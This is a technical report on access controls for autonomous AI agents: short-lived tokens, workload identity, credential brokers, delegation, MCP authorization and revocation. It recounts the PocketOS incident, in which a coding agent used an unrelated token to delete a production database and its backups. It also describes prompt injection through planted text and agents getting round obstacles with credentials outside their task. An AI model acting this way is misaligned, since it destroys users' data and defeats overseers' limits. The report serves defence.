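# Just-in-time access and unified logging as controls for autonomous software agents

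## What the two controls do and why agents need them

Just-in-time access and unified logging are two security controls. Just-in-time access gives a person or program a permission when a task needs it and removes it automatically afterwards. Unified logging joins the records that separate systems write about the same task, so that someone can later follow the task from beginning to end. Organisations have long used both controls for their staff and ordinary software, and they now also use them for autonomous agents. An agent here is software in which a language model pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing actions and carrying them out through tools, which can be anything from a file search to a command that changes a database.

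Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a database job. The job copies the day's orders into a reporting table every night, and it has failed for the last two nights. The agent has to read the job's logs, change one column of the reporting table and deploy a corrected version.

The quickest way to let an agent repair a database table is to give it the administrator key already in the team's configuration file. That key also gives access to every other table, the backups and the list of accounts, and it will still work long after the repair. If the agent misreads the error and tries to delete the customer table, nothing stops it. The database log will then show that the administrator deleted a table at 02:14. If three engineers, a backup script and two agents share the key, nobody can tell from that entry which of them did it.

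Under just-in-time access, the engineer's request leads instead to a grant, which is a recorded decision that the agent may read this job's logs, alter the reporting table and deploy this one service for the next hour. The database rejects the agent's attempt to delete the customer table, and after the hour it rejects all the agent's other requests too. The unified log links the engineer's request, the grant, the agent's calls and the database's own entries through a correlation identifier, a value attached to every step of a task. The agent can still ruin the reporting table, because its task requires permission to change that table.

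### The agent loop

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) breaks an agent's work into six steps. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is still a work in progress, though a working group has since adopted it, according to its IETF page. The table applies the six steps to the repair and marks where a credential is involved and where a record can be created.

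| Step | In the repair | Credential in use | Possible record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The engineer asks for the repair | The engineer's own login | Who asked, for what, and when |
| 2. Context to the model | The agent sends the request, the tool descriptions and any earlier results | The agent's credential for the model service | The text that the model received |
| 3. Model output | The model proposes a search of the job's logs | None | The proposed call |
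| 4. Tool call | The agent calls the service that stores the logs | The agent's credential for that service | The call, the decision to allow or refuse it, and the service's own entry |
| 5. Result | Log lines come back and become context for the next round | None | The returned text |
| 6. Reply | The agent reports that the job runs again | None | The reported outcome |

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the model or the agent's own logic ends the task, which might take a dozen rounds for a repair like this. The agent acts on other systems in step 4. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, therefore uses the tool call as its unit of analysis, since identity, permission and policy all have to come together at that moment. Step 4 can also produce a record that does not depend on the agent. The agent's own software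 records what the model proposed, and a fault in that software can corrupt the entry, but the database keeps a separate record of what it did.

In step 3, the model only produces text, and the software around it attaches the credential and makes the call. Kasselman and colleagues require this separation. They say the model must have no access to the agent's credentials, because text it reads could induce it to use or disclose them.

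### The terms, and where the two controls come from

A credential is data that proves an identity or carries a permission, such as a key, a certificate or a token. Authentication checks who is making a request. Authorization determines whether that party may do what it requests. People often confuse the two, but Surapani and colleagues separate them because they fail differently. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. In the repair, authentication establishes that the call comes from the repair agent, and authorization determines whether it may access the customer table.

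A grant's scope is the set of actions and resources it covers. Standing privilege is permission that stays in force whether or not a task needs it, such as the administrator key in the configuration file. Badman and Kosinski (2026) point out in *What is just-in-time access?* that most people think of restricted access in terms of scope and forget about time. Their example is an administrator who needs a database a few times a month but can reconfigure it at any time. IBM, which sells just-in-time access systems, published the explainer.

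A grant limits an agent only if an enforcement point can refuse calls that fall outside it. Every action has to pass through this point. In the repair, it could be the database or a gateway in front of the database. Many teams put the check inside the agent's own program, which *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes as the weakest place for it. A fault in the program can also disable the check, and the same team changes both under the same deadlines.

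Both controls rest on ideas in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which defined authorization as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that holds authorizations and is therefore the unit of accountability. The paper's first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, lists eight design principles, two of which matter most here. One is least privilege, which means that every program and every user should work with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder argued mainly that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that when somebody misuses a privilege, an auditor has fewer programs to examine if fewer programs hold it.

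Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that store the result of an earlier check to save time, because the authority may have changed since. They also saw that access is awkward to revoke while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting them off at once may ruin the work. Revoking an agent's access while it is altering a table poses the same problem.

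Temporary access came into use through privileged access management, the branch of security for administrators' accounts. Badman and Kosinski describe the usual sequence. Someone requests access to a resource for a stated reason and period, passes an extra identity check, and waits for a decision made by a person or under a written policy. If the request is approved, the system grants access, records the session, and revokes access when the period ends.

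### Why agents fit these controls badly

An incident that the AI Incident Database dates to 24 April 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties. A coding agent was doing a routine task for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, in the company's staging environment, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. According to the founder, Jer Crane, whose account the AI Incident Database reproduces, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, found an unrelated token and used it to delete the company's production database and the backups attached to it. The deletion took nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a summary marked as AI-generated, reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway, the cloud provider, later restored the data.

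Abdelwahab gives Railway's own version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token was long-lived, was stored on the user's machine and covered everything in the customer's account. Railway offered tokens limited to as little as one environment of one project, but Abdelwahab concedes that its interface did not make this choice obvious. A token limited to another project or environment would not have given access to the production data. He also writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, and that Railway's systems carried out the request exactly as they would have for an ordinary deployment script.

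An ordinary script does what its author wrote, so a security team can read the code, list the calls it will make and grant permission for those. The team cannot list an agent's calls in advance, because the model produces them as it runs. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* that traditional software has a largely pre-programmed workflow, while an agent can decide its workflow as it goes, depending on the task and on what it has read. Taking that freedom away would remove the reason for using an agent, which Oswal and Cadeddu say is meant to attempt things nobody anticipated.

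Approval by a human administrator suits a person who needs access twice a week, but Badman and Kosinski note that a service account may request access thousands of times a day, so a written policy has to decide most cases, with a human approver for the sensitive ones. An agent may also exist for only a single task, and one engineer can start many copies of it. Registering each new account by hand will either delay the work or, as Oswal and Cadeddu expect, lead people to run their agents outside the controls.

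Agents also read text written by strangers. The log lines in the repair may contain a customer's free-text order note, which enters the model's context alongside the engineer's instructions. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email inbox, which the agent needs permission to read and through which anyone can send it instructions.

Agents often work through a person's account because that is the easiest way to set them up. The services an agent calls then record its actions under the person's name. Oswal and Cadeddu object that this destroys attribution where it matters most, since someone reading the logs later can't tell the agent's actions from the person's.

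Researchers disagree about how new all this is. Oswal and Cadeddu, who build a commercial product for the purpose and offer no measured results, hold that an agent differs in kind from both a user and a service. Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as one more workload (a running program with an identity of its own) and complain that newcomers keep reinventing existing mechanisms. Kasselman and colleagues have the better case on identity, and Oswal and Cadeddu build on the same kind of workload identity themselves. But the existing standards do not specify which permissions an agent should get for a given task. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn a task in plain language into a list of permissions, but they leave the method out of their draft. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has also identified this gap. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and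 AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions nobody can fully predict.

### Four ways things go wrong

The simplest risk is that an agent makes a mistake. While repairing a database, it might misread an error and alter the wrong column, or confuse the production database with the trial copy. Access limits restrict the damage to what the agent was given access to, and a log shows the engineer which change to undo.

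Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page, a document or the order note in the job's logs. The agent may then carry out the instructions as if they came from its user. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a way round authorization, because the agent uses the authority of the person who set the task to follow text that has none. Access limits reduce what the planted instructions can reach, but an attacker can still steer the agent into misusing a permission it properly holds. A log that includes what the agent read can help an investigator trace the instructions to their source.

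A thief may also copy a credential and use it without the agent. Badman and Kosinski report that IBM's security team found abuse of valid accounts in 32% of the incidents it responded to in a year. IBM's study of data breaches puts the time to contain a breach involving stolen or compromised credentials at about 246 days. These figures cover all kinds of accounts, not just those of agents, but they suggest how long a thief can use a permanent key. Early expiry limits how long a stolen copy works, narrow scope limits what it can reach, and a log can expose its use by showing calls that match no task.

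The last kind is an agent that exceeds its task to reach its goal. Nobody has deceived it or stolen anything. The agent meets an obstacle and works around it, for instance by using a credential that nobody gave it for that purpose. An enforcement point can refuse a call outside the grant, and a log of refused calls can alert a reviewer that the agent is trying to exceed its limits. These limits hold only if the agent cannot reach a broader credential. A one-hour grant for the repair achieves little if the agent can still read the old administrator key in the configuration file.

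The PocketOS deletion belongs partly here and partly under honest mistakes. On Abdelwahab's reading, the agent wrongly judged deletion to be a reasonable step towards fixing something else, and it carried out the deletion with a token from outside its task. A narrower token would have blocked the call whatever led to it, so the distinction hardly matters for limiting access. But it is important to the people deciding whether to keep using the agent, and they need a record of what the model had read and proposed just before the call.

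### Before the action and after it

Access limits take effect before or during an action. Oswal and Cadeddu write that an authorization decision has to come before the effect, "or it is not a control but a report." People mostly use log entries after the event. No reviewer could have read the PocketOS entries and stepped in within nine seconds.

The two controls partly overlap. Kasselman and colleagues count monitoring as a security control in its own right, because a warning from one system can lead others to reduce an agent's access or end its session while the task is still running. This helps when an hour-long task does harm gradually, but not when a single call deletes a database. Logs can also inform later grants of access. If the records of twenty repairs contain no call to the customer table, the engineer has good reason to leave that table out of the next grant.

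## How an agent obtains a short-lived credential

The engineer's request for the database repair leads to a grant, but the grant is a record in another system, so the database needs something it can check when a call arrives. This is usually a token, a short piece of signed data that states who may do what and until when. The authorization server, the service that decides on access requests, issues the token after the agent proves that it is the repair agent, which normally requires another credential.

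### The first credential

An agent needs one credential to get another, which engineers call the bootstrap problem. Putting a password for the authorization server in the agent's configuration file would create another standing secret, and anyone who copied the file could log in as the agent.

The platform that runs an agent usually identifies it. Because the platform started the program, it can check which software is running, on which machine and under which account, so the agent does not have to present a secret. Kasselman and colleagues call this check a posture assessment in their IETF draft, which covers the whole process. The check can use evidence from the machine's hardware, measurements that reveal altered software, or the scheduling system's data on where the program runs. For riskier work, the platform may require several independent signals. If the check succeeds, the platform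 issues a short-lived identity credential, which usually ties the agent's name to a private key. The agent signs messages with this key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signatures.

The repair agent's name looks like a web address. Under SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a widely used standard for identifying running software, it might be `spiffe://example.com/agents/db-repair`. An IETF working group called WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is writing a more general version. Kasselman and colleagues require every agent to have exactly one such identifier.

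The identity credential only authenticates the agent, and the authorization server decides separately what the agent may do. Because the credential alone grants no access, the platform can issue one automatically to every new copy of an agent and leave permissions to the owners of the data. The credential also does not guarantee how the agent will behave. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, stresses that a workload credential can prove that a trusted process is running but not what the process will do next.

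This solution shifts trust to the platform, so anyone who controls the platform can obtain the identity of every agent on it. The check is also weaker on a developer's laptop, because most desktop operating systems cannot reliably confirm which program asked for a signature. Ganesan (2026) concedes this limitation of his own design in *Agent Authenticator*.

Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed strings that a program sends with every call. Carleton (2026) gives one reason for the sharing in *Workload Authorization Grant*, an exploratory draft. The person who creates an agent usually lacks the authority to set up credentials in the systems it will use, so all the agents end up using one credential that somebody arranged earlier. Carleton proposes that an administrator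 approve the agent platform once. The authorization server would then accept a new agent the first time it appears with a statement signed by that platform, and the agent's permissions would depend on properties in the statement, such as its team or role.

### From identity to a token

The agent now requests access from the authorization server. Most systems do this with OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens where a user lets one app read data held by another. In the repair, the agent sends the engineer to the authorization server in a web browser. She logs in there, so the agent never handles her password. Once she approves the access, the server returns a one-time code to the agent. The agent exchanges the code for a token, which requires it to authenticate with its own identity credential. An agent that works without a user, such as one that checks the job every night, requests access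 for itself with only its identity credential.

The authorization server checks the request against the engineer's own permissions and what the organisation's policy allows this agent to do. If she cannot alter the reporting table herself, she cannot authorise the agent to alter it. The policy might also bar every agent from the customer table, whoever makes the request. The server can refuse a sensitive request or require a person to confirm it first. But it checks only the requested permissions, so it cannot determine whether the repair needs them.

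If the server approves the request, it issues a token. An illustrative one for the repair might contain these fields:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "client_id": "spiffe://example.com/agents/db-repair",
  "sub": "engineer-417",
  "aud": "https://reporting-db.example.com",
  "scope": "reporting_table.alter",
  "iat": 1794301200,
  "exp": 1794304800
}
```

- `client_id` identifies the agent that requested the token.
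- `sub`, short for subject, identifies the person for whom the agent acts. With both fields, the database can record that the repair agent made a change on behalf of engineer 417. If an agent acts for itself, `sub` contains the agent's own identifier.
- `aud`, short for audience, is the service that should accept the token, and every other service should refuse it. The engineer's grant also covers the job's logs and the deployment service, so the agent would get a separate token for each of those.
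- `scope` lists the permitted actions.
- `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. It is 3,600 seconds after `iat`, the time of issue, so this token works from 09:00 to 10:00 UTC on 10 November 2026.

The remaining field, `iss`, identifies the authorization server that issued the token. The server signs the token, so changing `scope` or `exp` would make the signature invalid. Anyone who obtains the token can still read it, because signing does not encrypt the contents.

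When the agent sends a command with this token, the database verifies the signature and checks that `aud` contains its own address, `exp` has not passed and `scope` includes the action. It can do this without contacting the authorization server. Kasselman and colleagues also require the database to consider the identities of the agent and the person. An attempt to delete the customer table fails because the scope does not cover it.

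Some authorization servers instead issue tokens that look like random strings, and the service has to query the server to interpret each one. Kasselman and colleagues prefer these where privacy matters, because the token itself reveals nothing about the user. The disadvantage is that the service depends on the authorization server whenever it checks a token.

At 10:00, the database stops accepting the token. If the repair is still going on, the agent has to request another, and the authorization server decides again whether to issue one. The identity credential has a separate expiry time. The platform replaces it shortly before it expires if the agent still passes the platform's check.

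Carleton's draft shows how the two time limits add up when someone retires an agent. The platform stops signing statements for it. In his example, a signed statement is valid for five minutes, and the agent could exchange it for an access token just before it expires. If access tokens last an hour, the retired agent could keep working for up to 65 minutes.

### What a thief can do with each form

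A copied credential is more useful to a thief if it works on its own. A bearer token works for anyone who holds it. The token above is a bearer token, so a thief who finds it in a log file at 09:15 can alter the reporting table for the next 45 minutes.

Proof of possession prevents a thief who has copied only the token from using it. The authorization server adds a fingerprint of the agent's public key to the token, and the agent must show with each connection or request that it holds the matching private key.

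The table compares the main forms. X.509 certificates are the kind websites use to prove their identity. SVID stands for SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document, and JWT stands for JSON Web Token, the signed format used in the example above. A transaction token carries permission for one transaction between the internal parts of a service.

| Form | Purpose | What a thief with a copy can do |
|---|---|---|
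| Static API key | Access, often to a whole account | Use everything the key covers until someone replaces it |
| X.509 certificate (SPIFFE and WIMSE) | Identity | Nothing without the private key; with it, pose as the agent until the certificate expires |
| Workload Identity Token (SPIFFE and WIMSE) | Identity | The same as with the certificate |
| JWT-SVID (SPIFFE) | Identity | Pose as the agent to the service in `aud` until it expires |
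| OAuth access token, bearer | Access | Make any call within its scope until it expires |
| OAuth access token tied to a key | Access | Nothing without the private key |
| Transaction token | One internal transaction | At most repeat the same transaction until it expires |

A stolen identity credential can be worse than a stolen access token. It gives no access by itself, but a thief can use it to pose as the agent to the authorization server and request new access tokens for as long as the credential lasts.

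The agent can prove that it holds its key in several ways. In mutual TLS, the agent and the service both present certificates and prove that they hold the private keys when they open an encrypted connection. This works well when the two connect directly, but many companies route calls through a gateway that ends the agent's connection and opens a new one to the service. The service then receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's.

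The agent can instead sign a separate token created for each request, or sign parts of the request itself. The separate token, called a WIMSE proof token, contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the identity token. HTTP message signatures cover parts of the request, including a fingerprint of its contents, so a thief cannot alter those parts without invalidating the signature. Kasselman and colleagues warn that someone who captures a signed message may still be able to resend it. Short lifetimes reduce this risk, as does a recipient that rejects any unique number it has seen before.

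SPIFFE certificates are widely used, but the WIMSE standards were still unfinished in mid-2026. According to IETF minutes from July, the editors hoped to finish the credential and proof-token drafts before the next meeting.

Proof of possession protects against the use of a copied credential but doesn't prevent misuse of the original. Malicious software on the agent's machine may be able to sign requests with the key without copying it, even if a security chip holds the key. If a planted instruction leads the agent to make a harmful call, the agent signs that call correctly with its own key.

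### Passing authority to sub-agents and tools

The repair agent might start a sub-agent to search the logs while it works on the table, and the deployment tool it uses will call other services. The easiest way to give them all access is to forward the agent's own token.

Kasselman and colleagues advise against tools forwarding the tokens they receive. A forwarded token passes through more systems, any of which may write it to a log or crash report, and someone who finds it can use it for a new transaction with different details. Forwarding also tends to make tokens valid at more services. A service should accept only tokens with its own address in `aud`, so a team that relies on forwarding has to list every service in the chain. Each of those services can then use the token at all the others. For instance, the build service could alter the reporting table, and the database would record the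 change under the repair agent's name.

In token exchange, the holder of a token sends it to the authorization server and receives a different one for the next step. The new token can identify both the person whose authority it carries and the program now acting. For example, a repair agent could obtain a token for its sub-agent that permits only reading one job's logs and expires after ten minutes. If the sub-agent then reads a planted instruction to change a database table, it has no token that the database will accept.

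For delegation to be safe, the agent's permissions should be a subset of the engineer's, and the sub-agent's a subset of the agent's. Each new credential should also expire no later than the one it was derived from. Under these rules, a sub-agent can never gain a permission the engineer did not have, however long the chain becomes. Token exchange does not guarantee this by itself, because the authorization server's policy determines what the new token contains. Ganesan's proposal makes the subset rule compulsory for services, actions and expiry times.

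Transaction tokens apply the same idea inside a service. When the deployment service receives the agent's access token, it exchanges that token for a transaction token that covers only this deployment of this version. The service's internal components pass the transaction token among themselves. A thief who finds it in one of their logs cannot use it to deploy a different version.

When the next service belongs to another organisation, a different authorization server usually protects it. The agent first exchanges its token for a signed statement that the other server accepts, then presents the statement to that server to obtain a local token. The two organisations must already have agreed to trust each other's statements.

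Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles one hop of delegation well but has no adequate way to verify a chain of several. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, likewise argues that existing mechanisms were designed for one organisation's systems and a few hops.

At the WIMSE meeting in July, Karthik Rampalli presented a proposal for a related problem, in which sub-agents use the credentials of the agent that started them, so all their requests appear to come from that agent. According to the IETF minutes, one participant raised a good objection, asking how sub-agents could share a credential that requires proof of possession. Another suggested that parts of OAuth could already prevent the sharing. Both measures help against accidental sharing, but not when an agent deliberately signs requests for its sub-agents, because the service cannot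 distinguish those requests from the agent's own.

Token exchange also needs a call to the authorization server at every hop. With macaroons, a design from 2014, the holder can restrict a token without contacting anyone. The issuer calculates a first signature from a secret key *k* and the token's identifier:

s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

HMAC is a calculation that mixes a secret with a text and that nobody can feasibly run backwards. To add a restriction such as "only this job's logs", the holder calculates a new signature with the old one as the secret, and passes on only the new signature:

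s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only this job's logs")

A sub-agent that receives s₁ can add further restrictions in the same way, but it cannot remove this one, because it would need s₀. The service knows *k*, so it can repeat the calculation, compare the result and check that the request meets every restriction. But every service that checks a macaroon needs *k* or has to ask somebody who has it, and anyone with *k* can also create new tokens.

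Biscuit, a later design, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures, so any service can check a token without being able to create one. The holder writes the restrictions in a small logic language, which allows more precise conditions.

Both designs suit agents that start many short-lived sub-agents, since narrowing a token takes a fraction of a second and puts no load on the authorization server. But the agent has to choose to narrow the token, and if it passes on the original, the sub-agent gets all of its permissions. In their basic form, both designs also use bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can use it within its restrictions.

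### Keeping the secret away from the model

Even a narrow, short-lived token can leak if the model can read it. A common way to keep credentials from the model is to use a broker, a separate component that holds them and attaches them to approved calls.

In the repair, the agent's software sends the model's proposed change to the broker. The broker compares the change with the grant, attaches the token, sends the call to the database and returns the result without the token. The model therefore has no passwords to reveal, even if an order note in the logs contains an instruction to reveal them all.

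The broker also has to control where each call goes, or a planted instruction could make it send the database token to an attacker's server. Ganesan's design takes the destination from the live encrypted connection, so the model can request an action but cannot choose which service the credential is for. Browsers protect passkeys (keys that replace passwords) the same way, by checking the site's address themselves rather than relying on the user to notice a fake one.

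If the broker and the agent share an account, an agent that can execute commands may be able to read the broker's secrets, along with any other file or setting available to that account. Ganesan therefore runs the key holder under separate privileges and treats the agent and every program it starts as untrusted. He cites a 2025 incident in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, where any local program could read them. A broker under a separate account would have protected the credentials it held, but not copies developers had left in ordinary files.

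A broker does not prevent an agent from misusing a permission it has. The model can still generate a request to drop a column from the reporting table, and the broker will attach the token if the grant allows table changes. Other software on the machine might impersonate the agent and send requests to the broker. Someone who breaks into the broker gets all the secrets it holds, many of which may be ordinary bearer tokens. Because of this last risk, Ganesan considers existing brokers and secret stores only a partial solution.

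### The case for combining existing standards

Most of the mechanisms above predate agents built on language models. A draft by Kasselman and colleagues combines them in a model called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), without defining a new protocol. The model starts with an identifier for each agent, then adds credentials, a way to issue and renew them, authentication, and authorization. Each layer depends on the ones before it. Monitoring, policy and compliance sit above these layers.

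Version 03 of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, dated 6 July 2026, was the last individual version. According to the draft's IETF page, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims` replaced it after the WIMSE working group adopted it. Adoption means only that the group has agreed to work on the text. The IETF has not approved it as a standard, and its details may change.

In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo, who co-wrote the draft and works at Amazon's cloud division, argues for the approach. He writes that the field has an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap, since every part of AIMS is already a published standard, a mature draft or a specification in use somewhere. He accepts that agents are riskier than ordinary software, partly because they often cross between organisations, but he thinks the differences call for small additions to existing standards. For example, a draft on transaction tokens for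 agents adds one field for the acting agent and another for the limits on its work.

AIMS rejects static API keys as a form of agent identity. Such a key works for anyone who has it, does not identify the agent, usually lasts a long time and is hard to replace. If an older system accepts only its own kind of credential, the agent should exchange its short-lived identity credential for one of that kind. Lombardo reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let programs log in with workload credentials instead of static keys, which is evidence that the approach works outside a draft.

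The main dispute within the IETF is whether an agent is simply a workload. The minutes record support for AIMS, although two of the supporters appear to be among its authors. One participant objected that the draft conflates definitions. Another did not believe that all agents are workloads, and gave the example of an agent that has only a client identifier and a fixed secret. Such an agent may run on a laptop or in another company's service, with no platform that could identify it in the way AIMS requires.

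Otsuka and colleagues go further and argue that identity systems for agents need to be designed from first principles. In April 2026, they rated AIMS as a partial solution and noted that its security sections were unfinished. The July version of AIMS has a security section, but it mainly refers readers to the security advice in the standards AIMS combines. Otsuka and colleagues' strongest argument is that a credential cannot guarantee what an unpredictable agent will do. A new credential format would not change that, so the argument supports strict permissions more than it supports replacing SPIFFE or OAuth. Their criticism of long delegation chains is more serious for AIMS, because the existing standards are least complete in that area.

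### Proposals made for agents

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, starts with the laptop case, where AIMS is weakest. Each combination of agent and service has its own key, which stays in security hardware. Before an agent can use a key, a named person must sign a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate lists the allowed services and actions, identifies the actions that need fresh approval, and sets an expiry time.

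Before the agent acts, the key holder checks the action against the mandate and signs a statement containing the service's address, the action and a counter that rises each time. The service checks the statement and issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key. If the counter does not rise, someone may have copied the key, and the service revokes it. Unlike a platform's identity credential, the signed mandate links each credential to the person who authorised it.

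Ganesan has not built a full version, so nobody knows how fast or usable the system would be. He judges that it would have blocked or contained all five incidents he examined, but he bases this on incident reports, not a test. The proposal overlaps with AIMS because it uses OAuth, token exchange and cloud workload identity to connect to existing services. It mainly adds the hardware key and the human signature.

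*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) would eliminate bearer tokens and shared secrets altogether by having agents sign every request. The August version describes four ways for an agent to obtain access, ranging from a service that relies only on the agent's identity to an arrangement among four parties. This would remove the risk from copied tokens, but services would first have to support a new protocol. Carleton's extension of AIMS requires much less change from services, since only the part of the authorization server that issues tokens has to change. But his signed statement is itself a bearer credential, and the draft leaves proof of possession for later.

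### The rules of the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that programs called MCP servers use to offer tools to agents. The current version dates from 28 July 2026. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login systems, explains that MCP uses OAuth, with a separate authorization server issuing the token and the MCP server checking it.

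The agent's software must name the MCP server it wants to use when it requests authorization and again when it requests the token, and the resulting token should work only at that server. The server must check that the token is meant for it. WorkOS reports that developers still often leave out both steps, although naming the server has been compulsory since June 2025. A server that skips the check may accept a token issued for a different service, which the `aud` (audience) field is meant to prevent.

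The July version also changed how an agent's software identifies itself to an authorization server. Previously, unknown software could register automatically. MCP now discourages this and recommends that the software publish a description of itself at a web address, which serves as its `client_id`. According to the change log of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the software must also store its login credentials separately for each authorization server and never use them with another. If a malicious MCP server directs an agent to an authorization server that the attacker controls, this rule forbids the agent from presenting credentials it obtained elsewhere.

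But these rules apply only where developers use them. The Model Context Protocol's authorization page, in the draft before the July version, makes authorization optional. Under that draft, MCP servers that run on the agent's own machine and communicate through standard input and output should take credentials from their environment instead. A local agent may be able to read those credentials, so a careful team would still put a broker between the agent and the credentials.

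Two surveys, both from before the July rules, suggest that many MCP servers are far from meeting them. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers, of which 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. Mittelstand Cafe's *MCP-Spezifikation 2026-07-28*, a press text from a company with its own MCP product, cites a Fudan University preprint from May 2026 that found 7,973 servers reachable over the internet. Of these, 3,233 offered their tools without authentication. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one fault in each.

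MCP's authentication rules will probably keep changing. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up with the changes so far. In *The New MCP Roadmap*, MCP maintainers Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) list agent identity among the priorities for future versions. They have since announced a schedule of two releases a year.

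## What expiry, scope and revocation limit

A thief who copies the repair agent's token can change only the reporting table, and only until 10:00. Somebody can revoke the token before then, but only once they have a reason to.

### How many calls a stolen token allows

Suppose a thief copies a bearer token with a lifetime of T seconds and has no way to renew it. If the theft happens t seconds after issue and the thief makes r calls a second until the token expires, the number of calls is

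r × (T − t)

The worst case is a theft at the moment of issue, which allows rT calls. If theft is equally likely at any moment of the lifetime, half the lifetime remains on average, so the mean is rT/2. At 2 calls a second, this gives:

| Lifetime | Most calls possible | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1,800 | 900 |
| 1 hour, as in the repair | 7,200 | 3,600 |
| 24 hours | 172,800 | 86,400 |
| 90 days | 15,552,000 | 7,776,000 |

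The mean time a stolen token stays valid depends on when the theft is assumed to happen. Malicious software that stays on the agent's machine can take each token as it arrives, leaving nearly the token's full lifetime to use it. Someone who finds tokens in an old backup will mostly find expired ones.

A thief may also need time to find the token and work out what it opens. With a delay of d seconds, where d is less than T, the mean number of calls falls to r(T − d)²/2T. After a ten-minute delay, two-thirds of stolen 15-minute tokens have expired, and the mean drops from 900 calls to 100. The same delay lowers the mean for a 90-day key by only 1,200 calls, from 7,776,000.

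The number of calls an agent can make with a token depends as much on the rate limit as on the token's lifetime. If the database accepts only one call every ten seconds from the agent, a 15-minute token allows at most 90 calls.

But the number of calls is a poor measure of harm, and expiry limits only harm that takes longer than the token's lifetime. A single call deleted the PocketOS database in nine seconds, 1% of the lifetime of a 15-minute token. Copying data takes more calls, though often not many. If each call returns 1,000 customer records, a thief making two calls a second can copy 1.8 million records in 15 minutes, which for many companies is the whole customer table.

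### When the holder can renew

Many programs receive a refresh token together with their access token. A refresh token usually lasts much longer, and its holder can exchange it for new access tokens without asking the user again. A thief who has both can keep working after the access token expires. If D is the time until someone revokes the refresh token, the thief can also use the last access token issued before that, so the maximum becomes

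r × (D + T)

If revocation takes 12 days, a thief with 15-minute access tokens can make up to 2,075,400 calls. Shortening the token lifetime to five minutes would prevent only 1,200 of them.

A misbehaving agent can renew its access with its own identity credential, without stealing anything. The platform checks the agent again at each renewal, but an agent following a planted instruction may pass because it is still the same program on the same machine. The platform needs other evidence of misbehavior to justify refusing the renewal.

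The grant's end time also limits token renewal. In the repair, the authorization server should issue no more tokens for the reporting table after the engineer's hour is over. This stops an agent that carries on with the task, but not a thief who can pose as the agent and make new requests that a written policy approves automatically. The thief keeps access until someone revokes the agent's identity and the tokens already issued expire.

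A broad scope can undo the benefit of a short lifetime. At two calls per second, a five-minute administrator token allows 600 calls. A thief could use one of them to delete a table, or to create an account or permanent key that still works after the token expires. Permission to create credentials therefore deserves particular caution.

Expiry and revocation also don't undo the effects of earlier calls. The recipient of a payment may keep it, and a company cannot make someone forget a document they have read. Deletion is easier to reverse, if the service allows for it. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's dashboard already kept deleted storage volumes for 48 hours, while its API deleted them at once. After the PocketOS incident, Railway applied the same delay to both. The delay protects against a bad deletion even when the token never expires and gives access to everything.

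### Ending access before it expires

The easiest way to end an agent's access is to stop issuing tokens and let the existing ones expire. Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. The database in the repair can check a signed token by itself, so it receives no notice when a token is withdrawn. A token issued just before the decision to withdraw it will therefore work for its whole lifetime.

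A token may work slightly past its expiry time. The database compares that time with its own clock, which may be behind, and many services also accept a token for a short time after expiry to allow for clock differences. If the clock is 30 seconds behind and the database allows another 30 seconds, a 15-minute token works for 16 minutes.

With introspection, a service asks the authorization server whether a token is still active each time an agent presents it, so a revoked token fails at the next call. Asking every time is slow, however, so a service may cache each answer for a while. If it cached an answer just before revocation, the token keeps working until the cache entry expires. The error in the database's clock hardly matters here, because the authorization server decides whether the token is active and the service only has to measure how old the answer is.

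The authorization server can also send a notice when something changes. The OpenID Shared Signals Framework defines how systems exchange security notices, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines notices about access already in use, such as when a session ends or its risk level changes. Under the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, any participant may subscribe, including the agent, its tools and the services behind them, and subscribers should respond to a notice, for example by discarding their stored tokens. The database needs to subscribe itself, since a misbehaving agent might not discard its tokens.

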